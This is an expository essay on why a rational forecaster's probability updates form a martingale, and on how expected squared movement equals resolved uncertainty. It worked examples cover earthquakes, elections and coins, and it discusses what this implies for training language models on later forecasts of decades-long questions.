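# The variance of rational forecast updates as a limit on training signal

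## Rational forecasts and their updates

A probabilistic forecaster assigns a probability to an event and revises it as evidence comes in. Under probability theory, a forecaster who reasons correctly cannot expect her next revision to raise or lower the probability on average, because any reason to expect such a change should already be reflected in her current forecast. Economists have used this restriction to check whether people and betting markets update sensibly. It is also relevant to machine learning, where some researchers propose to train language models on questions about the distant future by using a model's later forecasts to correct its earlier ones.

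Suppose that in October 2026 a language model gives a 10% probability that an earthquake of magnitude 8 or more will occur on a particular fault before October 2056. A year later, someone asks it the same question. What probability should it give then? If the probability has changed, could the developers train the model on the change instead of waiting until 2056 to find out how good the original forecast was?

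The 10% is the model's forecast, p for short. An update is the change in the forecast from one date to the next, so a move to 12% in 2027 would be an update of plus 2 percentage points. The question resolves when its answer becomes known, which is the day of the earthquake if there is one and the deadline otherwise. From then on, the correct forecast is 1 if there was an earthquake and 0 if there wasn't. The deadline has to stay fixed, so in 2027 the question covers the remaining 29 years. If the model instead gave a probability for "the next 30 years" each year, it would be answering a new question each time, and its answers could differ even if its beliefs had not changed.

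In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) imagine a woman named Abigail whose probability for a Republican win in the next presidential election goes from 35% to 54%, then up to 78%, then down to 44%. An expert could check each move against the news that prompted it. They argue that an observer who knows nothing about elections can also judge the sequence, by checking whether it has the properties that any correct sequence of probabilities must have.

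### The martingale property

Suppose the model's forecast is 10% today, but it can work out that the expected value of next month's forecast is 15%. The evidence for that expectation is already available to the model, so today's forecast should be 15% too.

The formal version uses conditional expectation, which is the average of a quantity over everything that might still happen, weighted by how probable each possibility is given what the forecaster knows. For a rational forecaster,

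E[ next forecast | everything known now ] = current forecast.

Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale. For the proof, let the outcome be 1 if the earthquake strikes and 0 if it does not. Today's forecast is then the expected outcome given today's information, and next month's forecast is the expected outcome given today's information plus a month of news. Averaging next month's forecast over all the news that might arrive gives the expected outcome given today's information, which is today's forecast. The same argument works for any later date, so for the model at 10%, the forecasts it might give in 2030 or 2050 should also average 10%. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) study the probabilities a language model assigns when it answers one question many times, and they write the condition for any number of steps ahead.

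Bayes' rule shows where the average comes from. Suppose geologists will survey the fault during the coming year and report either high or low strain. If the earthquake is going to happen before the deadline, they report high strain with probability 3/4; if it is not, they report low strain with probability 3/4. (This ignores, for now, the chance that the earthquake strikes during the survey year.) The probability that the earthquake is coming and they report high strain is 0.10 × 0.75 = 0.075. The probability that no earthquake is coming and they report high strain anyway is 0.90 × 0.25 = 0.225. The total probability of a high-strain report is therefore 0.30, and the forecast after such a report is the share of that total in which the earthquake comes, 0.075 / 0.30, or 25%. The same calculation for low strain gives 0.025 / 0.70, or about 3.6%.

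| Report | Probability of the report | Forecast afterwards | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| High strain | 30% | 25% | +15 points |
| Low strain | 70% | 3.6% | −6.4 points |

The forecaster will certainly change her forecast by a good deal, but the probability-weighted average of her possible new forecasts is 0.30 × 25% + 0.70 × 3.6% = 10%, which is where she started. Augenblick and Rabin work through the same kind of signal starting from one half. The forecast is 3/4 or 1/4 after one signal and 9/10, 1/2 or 1/10 after two, and the average over the possible paths is still one half at each stage.

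The table also shows that a rational forecaster can know which direction an update is more likely to take. Here, she knows that a fall is more than twice as likely as a rise. Her expected update is still zero, because the rise would be larger than the fall by the same ratio. *Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) informally describes the property as the rule that nobody should be able to predict the direction of an update in advance, which is a little too strong. The formula it goes on to use correctly requires only that the expected update be zero at every starting forecast.

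Long-range questions are often lopsided in this way. Suppose there is no survey, and the 10% is spread evenly, so that each year carries the same chance of an earthquake, about 0.35%. If the first year passes quietly, the model's forecast should fall to about 9.7%, because there is one less year in which an earthquake could strike. If an earthquake strikes, the forecast goes to 100%. A quiet year is overwhelmingly likely, so the forecast should most likely fall slightly, but the two possible forecasts, weighted by their probabilities, still average 10%. Augenblick and Rabin give the opposite case, a politician who will win if he gets through the weeks before the election without a gaffe. With an even chance of a gaffe in each of three weeks, his probability of winning rises from 1/8 to 1/4 to 1/2 to 1 as long as he avoids one, and drops to 0 if he makes one. A steady run of small updates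 in one direction therefore doesn't prove that a forecaster is irrational.

### What the property assumes

A forecaster who follows Bayes' rule satisfies the martingale property under her own probabilities, whatever they are. An outsider will find the property in her record only if her starting probabilities match the process that generates the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin assume this match by giving their Bayesian a prior equal to the objective probability of the event. *Tests of Bayesian Rationality* (Molavi 2021) argues that without the assumption of an objectively correct prior, essentially nothing about the dynamics of belief is testable.

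When a forecaster starts from a wrong prior, an observer who knows the true probability can predict the average change in her forecast, even if she updates correctly. In the earthquake example, if the true probability is 2% but the forecaster believes it is 10%, the geologists will report high strain 26% of the time rather than the 30% she expects. Her forecast after the survey will then average about 9.1%, a fall of 0.9 points that she could not have predicted because, given her prior, she expects no change on average. Over a large set of such questions, her average forecast would have to fall from 10% to 2% by the time they had all resolved.

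The argument also requires that the forecaster forget nothing, since it treats next month's information as today's plus something more. This is an idealization for people, and a language model can violate it by design. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang et al., 2026) trains a model that searches a dated news collection and forecasts the same event on several dates before it resolves. The collection only grows from one date to the next, but the model sees only the articles its searches turn up, and in one version of the system it keeps no notes between dates. Two forecasts from such a system can each be the best possible reading of the articles behind them and still fail to form a martingale. Suppose the model finds the strain survey in 2027 and forecasts 25%, then misses it in 2028 and goes back to 10%. Anyone who knew how patchy the search was could have predicted a drop, and the drop does not reflect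 any evidence about the fault.

Finally, the forecaster must update by conditioning, which means that her probability after the survey must equal the probability she previously assigned to the earthquake given that survey result. If she jumps to 40% on a report of high strain, but updates correctly on a report of low strain, her forecast after the survey averages 14.5%. Before the survey, someone who knew her habits could expect her forecast to rise by 4.5 points. A predictable update in the data is thus a sign that at least one of these conditions fails, but it does not by itself identify which.

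### The reflection principle

Philosophers discuss much the same requirement under the name Reflection, which Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 in *Belief and the Will*. Under Reflection, a person's probability for an event, conditional on her later probability for it being r, should be r. Averaging over the possible values of r gives the martingale property. *Polarization is not standard Bayesian* treats the two as one principle, that a person's prior beliefs must match her best estimate of her later beliefs. The essay is about politics, where people who know whom they will spend time with can often predict how their opinions will shift. Standard Bayesian models cannot account for this predictability.

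Reflection is a slightly stronger condition than the next update averaging zero. A forecaster at 50% may know that she will soon move to 90% or 10%, with equal chances, on evidence that warrants moving only to 75% or 25%. Her next update averages zero, but she violates Reflection because the event's probability is only 75% if she moves to 90%. The error appears one step later in the sequence of forecasts. Her 90% forecasts come true three times in four, so on average they drift down before they resolve.

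Van Fraassen's original argument used bets placed at different times, which philosophers call a diachronic Dutch book. In a simple version, a forecaster gives the earthquake a 10% chance today and is certain to give it a 15% chance next month. A ticket that pays one dollar if the earthquake strikes is worth 10 cents to her now and will be worth 15 cents then. A bookmaker buys the ticket from her today for 10 cents and sells it back next month for 15, so she loses 5 cents whether or not the earthquake strikes.

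*Reflections on reflection* (1994) recounts that David Christensen and others attacked the principle for its unpalatable consequences. According to van Fraassen (1995), most of the critics' examples resemble the story of Ulysses, who foresees that the Sirens' song will derange his judgement. If Ulysses expects to be confident during the song that the rocks are harmless, he has no reason to become confident of it now. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, describes van Fraassen's principle as one about learning, or about favourable changes of opinion in general. On that reading, the principle does not apply to Ulysses's case.

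A later forecast deserves deference when it rests on the earlier evidence plus more, and when the forecaster reasons at least as well as before. These conditions matter for training because a later version of a language model will often meet them, but may not if its search no longer finds a document the earlier version used or its latest round of training has introduced a bias.

### Training on later forecasts

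The Brier score of a forecast is its squared distance from the outcome. A 10% forecast of an earthquake scores 0.81 if the earthquake strikes and 0.01 if it does not. Lower scores are better. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting the probability she believes.

That makes the score a natural reward for training, provided the outcome is known. Ye and colleagues train on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket, with forecast dates between August 2025 and February 2026. They score each dated forecast against the eventual outcome, so one event can provide a training signal for forecasts on several dates. *Future-as-Label* (2026) describes a similar method. The model being trained sees only information available at the time of the forecast, and a separate, frozen language model determines the outcome after the event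 has resolved. Both methods need resolved questions, and the earthquake forecast might not resolve until 2056.

In temporal consistency training, developers train a model to move its current forecast toward the one it gives next month or next year, using the later forecast in place of the missing outcome label. The idea goes back at least to Sutton's *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences* (1988), which gives the example of a weatherman who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. If he gives 50% on Monday and 75% on Tuesday, the method immediately raises the predictions for days like Monday, whereas a conventional method waits for Saturday. A comment under the forum post *Higher order forecasts* suggests a similar chain for questions about 2050, in which each year's forecasters predict next year's forecast. Arun proposes one for language models in *Recursive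 forecasting*, a post on the blog of the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The method is attractive because the model receives a training signal within a month or a year, before the question resolves. The martingale property explains why this signal could move forecasts in the right direction. The forecast with the smallest expected squared distance from next year's forecast is the average of what next year's forecast might be, and for a rational forecaster that average is the forecast she should give today.

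However, forecasts can be consistent without being accurate. If a model answered 10% to every question every year, its forecasts would agree perfectly until the day of resolution. Arun therefore regards a final comparison with the true outcome as essential. The chain of forecasts needs an anchor, a known outcome or other trusted value that ties it to the world.

Between anchors, training can use only the updates. Sutton's weatherman gets most of his evidence within five days, while evidence about the fault may arrive slowly over thirty years. Augenblick and Rabin prove that the squared movement a rational forecaster should expect over any period equals the uncertainty she should expect to resolve in it. Correct forecasts should therefore hardly move in a year that is expected to bring little news. In a year with no survey and no earthquake, the training target for the model's 10% forecast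 is 9.7%. How much can a model learn from a target so close to its existing forecast?

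## Why expected squared movement equals resolved uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin state their result in terms of two quantities, movement and resolved uncertainty.

Movement is the sum of the squared updates over a period. If a forecast goes from 10% to 25% and then back to 20%, its movement is 0.15² + 0.05², or 0.025. Because updates are squared, one large update counts for more than many small ones that cover the same distance. A single step from 10% to 30% has a movement of 0.04, while twenty steps of one percentage point add up to 0.002.

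The uncertainty of a forecast with probability p is p(1 − p), the variance of the outcome when it counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. It is highest at a forecast of 50%, where it equals 0.25, and falls to 0.09 at 10% and zero at 0% or 100%. Resolved uncertainty is the uncertainty at the start of the stretch minus the uncertainty at the end. Unlike movement, it can be negative. For example, when a forecaster goes from 10% to 25% on a report of high strain, her uncertainty rises from 0.09 to 0.1875.

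For a rational forecaster, expected movement equals expected resolved uncertainty over any period and for any kind of evidence. The strain survey from the previous section is a small example.

| Report | Probability | Forecast afterwards | Movement | Uncertainty afterwards | Resolved uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High strain | 30% | 25% | 0.0225 | 0.1875 | −0.0975 |
| Low strain | 70% | 3.6% | 0.0041 | 0.0344 | 0.0556 |
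| Weighted average | | 10% | 0.0096 | 0.0804 | 0.0096 |

The two averages agree, although movement and resolved uncertainty are far apart after either report.

### The proof

Write pₜ for today's forecast and pₜ₊₁ for the next one. Over this single step, movement minus resolved uncertainty is

(pₜ₊₁ − pₜ)² − [pₜ(1 − pₜ) − pₜ₊₁(1 − pₜ₊₁)].

Multiplying out the brackets gives

pₜ₊₁² − 2pₜpₜ₊₁ + pₜ² − pₜ + pₜ² + pₜ₊₁ − pₜ₊₁².

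The two pₜ₊₁² terms cancel, which leaves

2pₜ² − 2pₜpₜ₊₁ − pₜ + pₜ₊₁ = (2pₜ − 1)(pₜ − pₜ₊₁).

The forecaster already knows pₜ, so 2pₜ − 1 is a fixed number for her. By the martingale property, pₜ − pₜ₊₁ averages zero given everything she knows now. Their product therefore also averages zero, so expected movement equals expected resolved uncertainty over one step.

The same argument applies at each later date to whatever forecast she holds by then, so the difference between squared movement and resolved uncertainty averages zero at every step. The sum of these differences over a longer period therefore also averages zero. The one-step reductions in uncertainty add up to the uncertainty at the start minus the uncertainty at the end, because each intermediate value is added once and subtracted once.

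This equality is an instance of the law of total variance. Before the survey, the variance of the outcome is 0.09. After the report, the remaining variance will average 0.0804. The difference, 0.0096, is the variance of the updated forecast. Because the updated forecast averages 10%, the same as the initial forecast, its variance equals the expected squared update.

The difference between movement and resolved uncertainty is called excess movement, and the factor 2pₜ − 1 determines how mistakes affect it. Expected excess movement is positive if a forecaster's next forecast is predictably closer to 50% than her current one, and negative if it is predictably further away. The forecaster who starts at 10% when the true probability is 2% lowers her forecast by 0.9 points on average after the survey. Her expected excess movement is −0.8 × 0.009, or about −0.007, which means she moves too little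 for the certainty she gains.

At exactly 50% the factor is zero, so excess movement is zero whatever the forecaster does next. Someone who always went from 50% to 75% would violate the martingale property, but her movement of 0.0625 would equal the fall in her uncertainty. Augenblick and Rabin note that their test can never detect an error in updating from 50%. The identity follows from the martingale property but doesn't guarantee it.

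### Questions followed to resolution

Once a question resolves, no uncertainty is left. The uncertainty resolved over the question's whole life is therefore the uncertainty at the start, and the expected total movement is

p₀(1 − p₀),

where p₀ is the first forecast. For the earthquake question this is 0.09. It is 0.09 if geologists publish a survey every month, and it is still 0.09 if nobody learns anything until the answer arrives all at once. In that last case, the forecast makes a single jump. With probability 10% it jumps to 1, a movement of 0.81, and with probability 90% it drops to 0, a movement of 0.01. The average is 0.081 + 0.009 = 0.09.

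The numbers 0.81 and 0.01 are also the Brier scores a 10% forecast receives if the event happens and if it doesn't, respectively. A forecaster's expected total squared movement therefore equals the Brier score she expects her first forecast to receive, however many times she updates.

Augenblick and Rabin illustrate the result with two fair coins, tossed one after the other. A forecaster starts with a probability of 1/4 that both will land heads, so her expected total movement should be 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first toss is heads, she moves to 1/2, and the second toss takes her to 1 or 0. If the first toss is tails, she moves to 0 and stays there.

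| Tosses | Forecasts | Movement with all three forecasts | Movement with only the first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 1/4 → 1/2 → 1 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 | 9/16 |
| Heads, tails | 1/4 → 1/2 → 0 | 1/16 + 1/4 = 5/16 | 1/16 |
| Tails, heads | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Tails, tails | 1/4 → 0 → 0 | 1/16 | 1/16 |
| Average | | 3/16 | 3/16 |

The first toss satisfies the identity on its own. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2023) gives this one-step case for a forecaster at 25%. Her expected squared update must equal 0.25 × 0.75 minus the uncertainty she expects to have afterwards. In the coin example, the squared update is 1/16 whichever way the toss goes, and her uncertainty also falls by 1/16 on average, from 3/16 to 1/8.

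The last column of the table shows the squared movement recorded if nobody asks for her forecast between the tosses. It is larger for two heads, because one jump of 3/4 replaces two smaller rises. It is smaller for heads followed by tails, because the rise after the first toss offsets part of the fall after the second. If the first update is a and the second is b, skipping the middle forecast replaces a² + b² with (a + b)², which changes the total by 2ab. These changes cancel on average because, once the forecaster knows a, the expected value of b is zero, so 2ab averages zero.

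The expected movement over a year is therefore the same whether a researcher asks for forecasts every day, every month or only at the start and end. Asking more often splits the same expected total into more, smaller updates. Augenblick and Rabin explain this by treating the less frequent record as the complete record of a different forecaster who receives her news in batches. The same reasoning applies to a forecaster who never sees some of the evidence, provided she remembers what she has seen.

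The equation is older than its use as a test of rationality. Augenblick and Rabin found the version for resolved questions in a footnote to *The maximal variation of a bounded martingale* (Mertens and Zamir, 1977), where it appears without comment. Ely, Frankel and Kamenica used it in 2015 to study suspense and surprise, including how a storyteller or contest organizer should release information to keep an audience in suspense. Continuous-time versions appear in finance papers that estimate price volatility from high-frequency trading data.

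### How far a single path can stray

The identity holds on average over all possible paths, so squared movement and resolved uncertainty can differ on any one path. In Augenblick and Rabin's example, a forecaster starts at 50% and sees two noisy signals, each correct three times in four. If the signals agree, she ends at 90% or 10%, her squared movement totals 0.085, and she resolves 0.16 of uncertainty. If they conflict, she returns to 50%, her squared movement totals 0.125, and she resolves no uncertainty. The signals agree five times in eight, so both quantities average 0.1.

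Very large movements must still be rare. Movement can't be negative, so if it were often far above its expected value, the average would be too high. By Markov's inequality, a non-negative quantity exceeds twenty times its mean with probability at most 1/20. For a question that starts at 50% and runs to resolution, mean movement is 0.25, so a rational forecaster has at most a 5% chance of a movement above 5. Twenty one-way swings between 25% and 75% would add up to a movement of 5.

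Markov's inequality uses only the mean. Augenblick and Rabin also show that the variance of total movement is less than u₀(3/2 − u₀), where u₀ is the starting uncertainty. For a question that starts at 50%, this bound is 0.3125, and the one-sided Chebyshev inequality then lowers the 5% cutoff from 5 to 2.69. For a question that starts at 10%, the cutoff falls from 1.8 to 1.64.

These cutoffs are loose, because the identity also applies to the rest of a path from any point along it. However much a forecast has already moved, its expected remaining movement is at most 0.25. Augenblick and Rabin use this to prove that the 5% cutoff for a question starting at 50% is at most 4. Suppose that more than 5% of paths had a movement above 4. One update adds at most 1, so each of these paths must at some point have had a running total between 2 and 3. From there it needed more than 1 in further movement,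 and by Markov's inequality the chance of that is at most 1/4. So for every path that passes 4, at least three must end between 2 and 4. Together these paths would add at least 0.05 × 4 + 0.15 × 2 = 0.5 to the average, but the identity limits the average to 0.25.

A more complicated version of the argument lowers the cutoff to 2.065, and Augenblick and Rabin believe, based on numerical work, that the true value is near 1.31. Earlier theorems about martingales in general, which don't use the fact that probabilities stay between 0 and 1, give cutoffs of 3,600 and 1,087. Movement is ordinarily much lower than any of these limits. For a long run of signals that are each right 75% of the time, the 5% cutoff in simulations is about 0.65.

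No such limit exists for very small movements. Augenblick and Rabin return to the politician who wins unless he makes a gaffe, now giving him a long campaign and an even chance of getting through it without one. If he does, his probability of winning climbs from 50% to 100% in tiny steps. Over 100 days, the squares of those steps add up to about 0.0026, and the total approaches zero as the number of days grows. This path occurs half the time, so an observer who sees almost no movement can't conclude that the forecaster is irrational. The missing movement occurs in the other half of cases, where a gaffe drops the forecast from somewhere between 50% and 100% to zero.

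Movement is less evenly spread across outcomes in the earthquake question. If the chance of an earthquake is the same every year and thirty years pass without one, the forecast falls to zero by about a third of a percentage point a year, and its total squared movement is roughly 0.0003. The expected total at the outset was 0.09, about 300 times as much. There is a 90% chance that no earthquake occurs, so nearly all of the expected movement comes from the 10% of cases in which one does.

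With enough questions, total movement has a lower limit as well as an upper one. Augenblick and Rabin calculate that for 200 independent questions starting at 50%, total movement averages 50 and has at least a 95% probability of falling between 14.6 and 85.4, whatever the form of the evidence. For 20 questions, the same calculation gives an upper limit of 16.2 and no lower limit. They regard these limits as very conservative because they hold even for the least favourable pattern of evidence.

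### Other ways to measure movement

Squared updates treat a move from 1% to 2% the same as a move from 50% to 51%. An insurer might object, since the first move doubles the claims it should expect and the second hardly changes them. Information theory offers a pair of measures that put more weight on changes near 0% and 100%. In place of p(1 − p), it measures uncertainty by entropy,

−p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p),

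and in place of the squared update from p to q, it uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

By this measure, the move from 1% to 2% is about 20 times as large as the move from 50% to 51%. The proof is nearly the same as for squared movement. The divergence minus the fall in entropy simplifies to (p − q) × ln(p/(1 − p)). The logarithm depends only on the current forecast p, and p − q averages zero, so the expected divergence equals the expected fall in entropy. In the survey example, both are 0.0485.

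The same identity holds for many other pairs of movement and uncertainty measures, which Frankel and Kamenica (2019) identify in *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*. A measure of uncertainty qualifies if it is concave, meaning that its graph bows upward, and is zero when the forecaster is certain. The matching measure of movement is the gap, at the new forecast, between the graph and its tangent at the old forecast. This gap is the squared update for p(1 − p) and the Kullback-Leibler divergence for entropy. The possible new forecasts average to the old one, so the tangent's average height over them is its height at the old forecast, where it touches the graph. The average gap therefore equals the average drop in uncertainty.

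Frankel and Kamenica also ask which measures of movement have a matching measure of uncertainty. Such a measure of movement must be zero when the forecast does not change, must never be negative, and must have the same expected total whichever of two pieces of evidence the forecaster sees first. They prove that the measures that meet these conditions are exactly the ones that represent the benefit of news to someone with a decision to make.

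For example, suppose a city will reinforce its bridges if the probability of an earthquake exceeds 20%. If it reinforces them, it gains 0.8 if the earthquake comes and loses 0.2 if it doesn't. An update is worth something to the city only if it crosses the 20% threshold, and its value is then the distance from the threshold to the new forecast. A high-strain report raises the forecast from 10% to 25%, which is worth 0.05, and a low-strain report is worth nothing. Since high strain has a probability of 30%, the expected value of the survey is 0.015. The matching measure of uncertainty is the city's average loss from not knowing whether the earthquake will come. The survey reduces that loss by the same 0.015, from 0.08 to an average of 0.065.

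Averaging over many such decisions, with thresholds spread evenly from 0% to 100%, gives a measure proportional to the squared update. Frankel and Kamenica consider Augenblick and Rabin's choice of squared movement the most natural in this sense. Entropy corresponds to a collection of decisions whose thresholds are mostly close to 0% or 100%.

The most obvious measure of movement, the sum of the absolute changes, has no corresponding measure of uncertainty. With the two coins, the forecaster's absolute changes add up to 3/4 if the first toss is heads and 1/4 if it is tails, an average of 1/2. If she reports only her first and last forecasts, the average drops to 3/8. The expected total depends on how often she reports, so it can't equal the fall in any measure of uncertainty, which depends only on the first and last forecasts. Frankel and Kamenica prove that the same is true of every measure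 of movement that behaves like an ordinary distance.

The sum of absolute changes also has no fixed upper limit. Suppose a forecast starts at 50% and moves up or down by one percentage point at a time, with equal probability, until it reaches 0% or 100%. Each step has a squared size of 0.0001, and the expected total of the squares is 0.25, so the expected number of steps is 2,500. The absolute changes then add up to 25 on average, or 2,500 percentage points. With steps of a tenth of a point, the expected number of steps is 250,000, and on average the absolute changes add up to 250 while the squared changes still add up to 0.25.

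The expected sum of absolute changes has a limit only when the number of updates is fixed. Mertens and Zamir showed that over n updates, the largest possible expected sum grows in proportion to √n. For a forecast that starts at 50%, it is about 0.4√n, or roughly 4 for a hundred updates and 40 for ten thousand. *Repeated Games of Incomplete Information with Large Sets of States* (Sandomirskiy, 2012) gives a simpler upper bound, which Mertens and Zamir also found. For a yes-or-no question with starting forecast p₀, the bound is √(n × p₀(1 − p₀)), or 0.5√n when the forecast starts at 50%. It follows from the identity because, for a given expected total of squared changes, the expected sum of absolute changes is largest when all n changes are the same size.

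These results come from game theory, where they limit how much a player can gain over many rounds from knowing something her opponent does not. Neyman (2012), in *The Maximal Variation of Martingales of Probabilities and Repeated Games*, used the entropy version of the identity to extend these limits to questions with many possible answers. Entropy cannot fall by more than its starting value, and a standard inequality limits the absolute change at each step by the square root of the expected fall in entropy. For a question with d possible answers, the expected sum of the absolute changes in all the probabilities over n updates is therefore at most √(2n ln d). With 30 possible answers and 100 updates, this limit is about 26, compared with about 54 for the older one.

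### Quantities and dates

A forecaster who predicts in which of ten decades an event will occur gives ten probabilities. Each is a yes-or-no forecast, so the identity holds for each one, and the total expected squared movement equals the total uncertainty resolved. If the decades are equally likely at first, each has an uncertainty of 0.09, and the total expected squared movement until the question resolves is 0.9.

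Often, though, a forecaster reports only one number, such as the average year in which she expects the event. Augenblick and Rabin show that the expected sum of squared changes in this average equals the expected fall in the forecaster's variance for the quantity. An observer can calculate the variance from the forecast on a yes-or-no question, where a forecast of 10% implies a variance of 0.09, but not from an average date. A forecaster whose average date is 2056 might have a standard deviation of 10 years or 30. She should expect her squared changes to add up to 100 squared years before the question resolves if it is 10, and 900 if it is 30. If she shifts the date by five years every year for a decade, the squared changes total 250, which is a lot if her standard deviation was 10 years and unremarkable if it was 30.

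An observer who doesn't know the variance of a quantity can't rule out any sequence of expected values for it. Augenblick and Rabin imagine an expected value that bounces between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times. If it were a probability, a rational forecaster would almost never move this way. But if the quantity could turn out to be plus or minus ten billion, each drop from 0.99 to 0.01 might be nearly certain, balanced by a tiny chance of a jump to ten billion.

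Known limits on the quantity being forecast also limit the forecaster's variance. If everyone agrees that an event will occur between 2026 and 2126, and the forecaster's average is 2056, her variance can't exceed (2126 − 2056) × (2056 − 2026), or 2,100 squared years. The expected total of her squared forecast changes can't exceed that either.

A forecaster's expected date for an event can also move later every year without any error on her part. Suppose an event has a 1 in 30 chance of happening each year until it happens, so the average wait is 30 years. If a year passes without the event, the average wait is still 30 years, so the expected date moves one year later. If the event happens in the first year, the date moves 29 years earlier. The first change is 29 times as likely as the second, so the expected change is zero. The expected squared change is (29 × 1² + 29²)/30 = 29. The variance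 starts at 870 and stays there if the event doesn't happen, but drops to zero if it does, so the expected fall in variance is 870/30, which is also 29.

The calculation requires the average date, but forecasters often give a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Medians do not form a martingale. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to 2030 and a 40% chance to 2050. Her median is 2030. If she is about to learn the true date, her next median will be 2030 or 2050, with an expected value of 2038. She can predict that her median will rise by eight years on average, even though all her probabilities are correct.

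## The size of correct updates on decades-long questions

A rational forecaster should expect her squared updates on the earthquake question to add up to 0.09 by 2056. She can't work out from the identity how much of that total to expect in any one year, because that depends on when the evidence arrives.

### Evidence at an even pace

If the same amount of uncertainty resolves each year on average, the expected movement is 0.09/30, or 0.003 a year. The square root of this, the root-mean-square update, is about 5.5 percentage points, which is roughly how far the forecast should move in a year. The expected movement in a month is 0.00025, for a root-mean-square update of 1.6 points. In a day it is about 0.000008, for 0.3 points. These figures, and those in the table for other starting forecasts on a thirty-year question, are calculated rather than measured.

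| Starting forecast | Expected total movement | Root-mean-square update in a year | In a month | In a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 9.1 points | 2.6 points | 0.5 points |
| 10% | 0.09 | 5.5 points | 1.6 points | 0.3 points |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 1.8 points | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 0.6 points | 0.2 points | 0.03 points |

The monthly figure is more than a twelfth of the yearly one because updates in opposite directions partly cancel. Twelve monthly updates of 1.6 points typically leave the forecast about 5.5 points from where it started, not 19. For the same reason, the root-mean-square update shrinks only with the square root of the question's length. A question that starts at 10% and resolves at an even pace within one year has a root-mean-square update of 8.7 points a month. If it resolves over thirty years instead, the expected squared update is 30 times smaller,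 so the root-mean-square update is about 5.5 times smaller, or 1.6 points a month.

Fairly weak evidence can move a forecast by 5.5 points. Suppose geologists publish one measurement a year, which is as likely to raise the forecast as to lower it. The measurement will move the forecast from 10% to either 15.5% or 4.5% if it comes out high 77% of the time when the earthquake is coming and 47% of the time when it is not.

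Measured by entropy, the question starts with 0.47 bits of uncertainty, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss. At an even pace, about 0.016 bits resolve each year, so a year of news about the fault gives about 1/64 as much information as the result of a coin toss.

### The same uncertainty in one rare jump

A correct update can be large even when so little evidence arrives in a year. The earthquake question without any surveys, where each year carries the same 0.35% chance of an earthquake, is an example.

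| First year | Probability | Forecast afterwards | Squared update | Contribution to expected movement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earthquake | 99.65% | 9.68% | 0.00001 | 0.00001 |
| Earthquake | 0.35% | 100% | 0.81 | 0.00284 |
| Total | 100% | | | 0.00285 |

The expected movement is close to the 0.003 that an even pace would give, and it stays close in later years, rising to about 0.0032 in the thirtieth. The root-mean-square update is 5.3 points, but no year brings an update of that size, because the forecast either falls by 0.3 points or jumps by 90. The jump accounts for more than 99% of the expected movement.

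Someone who followed this question for a decade would have a 96.5% chance of never seeing the jump, only a gradual fall from 10% to 6.8%. The correct update is a fall of less than 0.03 percentage points in a month without an earthquake, and less than 0.001 percentage points in a day without one.

The identity limits the average squared update, so it limits how often large updates can occur but not how large they can be. If the expected movement in a year is 0.003, the probability of an update of 30 points or more is at most 0.003/0.09, or 3.3%. For an update of 90 points, it is at most 0.003/0.81, or 0.37%, and the earthquake comes close to that limit. The martingale property also limits how often large updates can occur. As Augenblick and Rabin point out, a rational forecaster can go from 5% to 100% at most 5% of the time.

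The geological measurement and the first year of waiting have nearly the same expected squared update, but the measurement reduces the expected entropy of the forecast about twice as much. The measurement, which moves the forecast by 5.5 points either way, reduces it by about 0.025 bits, while the first year of waiting reduces it by about 0.012 bits.

### Early and late evidence

Most of the news about many distant events comes shortly before they happen. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that an independent candidate will win the presidential election of 2056. She may learn very little about it before the candidates are known. If a tenth of the uncertainty, measured as variance, resolves in the first 25 years and the rest in the last five, her root-mean-square update is 1.9 percentage points a year (about half a point a month) in the first period and 12.7 points a year in the second.

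Other questions resolve much of their uncertainty early, so a distant resolution date doesn't guarantee small updates in the near future. For example, suppose a rail tunnel has a 10% chance of opening by 2056, and a parliament will vote on its funding next year. The vote has a 20% chance of passing. If it passes, the forecast rises to 45%, and if it fails, the forecast falls to 1.25%. The expected movement is 0.031, so one vote resolves about a third of the uncertainty in a thirty-year question, with a root-mean-square update of 17.5 points.

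### Forecasts close to 0% or 100%

A forecast of 1% has an uncertainty of 0.0099, about a ninth of that at 10%, so its updates must be smaller in mean square however early the evidence arrives. But they can't all be small relative to the forecast. If the uncertainty resolves evenly over thirty years, the root-mean-square update is 1.8 points a year. A forecast of 1% can fall by only one point, so some of the rises must be larger than 1.8 points.

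If a forecaster at probability p knows that her next forecast can't exceed q, her expected squared update is at most p(q − p), which she reaches when her next forecast is either q or zero. Suppose her question resolves at an even pace over 30 years. To resolve a thirtieth of her uncertainty, p(1 − p)/30, in one year, she needs a possible rise of at least (1 − p)/30. This is 3 percentage points from a forecast of 10%, and about 3.3 points from a forecast of 1% or 0.1%. A forecaster at 0.1% must therefore see some chance of reaching at least 3.4% within the year, 34 times her current forecast. The martingale property limits that chance to about 3%.

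The pattern is reversed for forecasts near 100%. Someone who is 99% sure that a bridge will still be standing in 2056 should usually see her forecast rise slightly, with a small chance of a large fall.

### Questions that share their news

A single question can go decades without a large update, so a developer who wants to learn from updates would follow many questions at once. Suppose she follows 100 faults for a year, each with a 10% chance of an earthquake over thirty years. That gives her 100 question-years, where a question-year is one question followed for one year. The expected total movement is 0.285. If the faults are independent, there is a 30% chance of at least one earthquake that year. In the other 70% of cases, the total movement is only 0.001.

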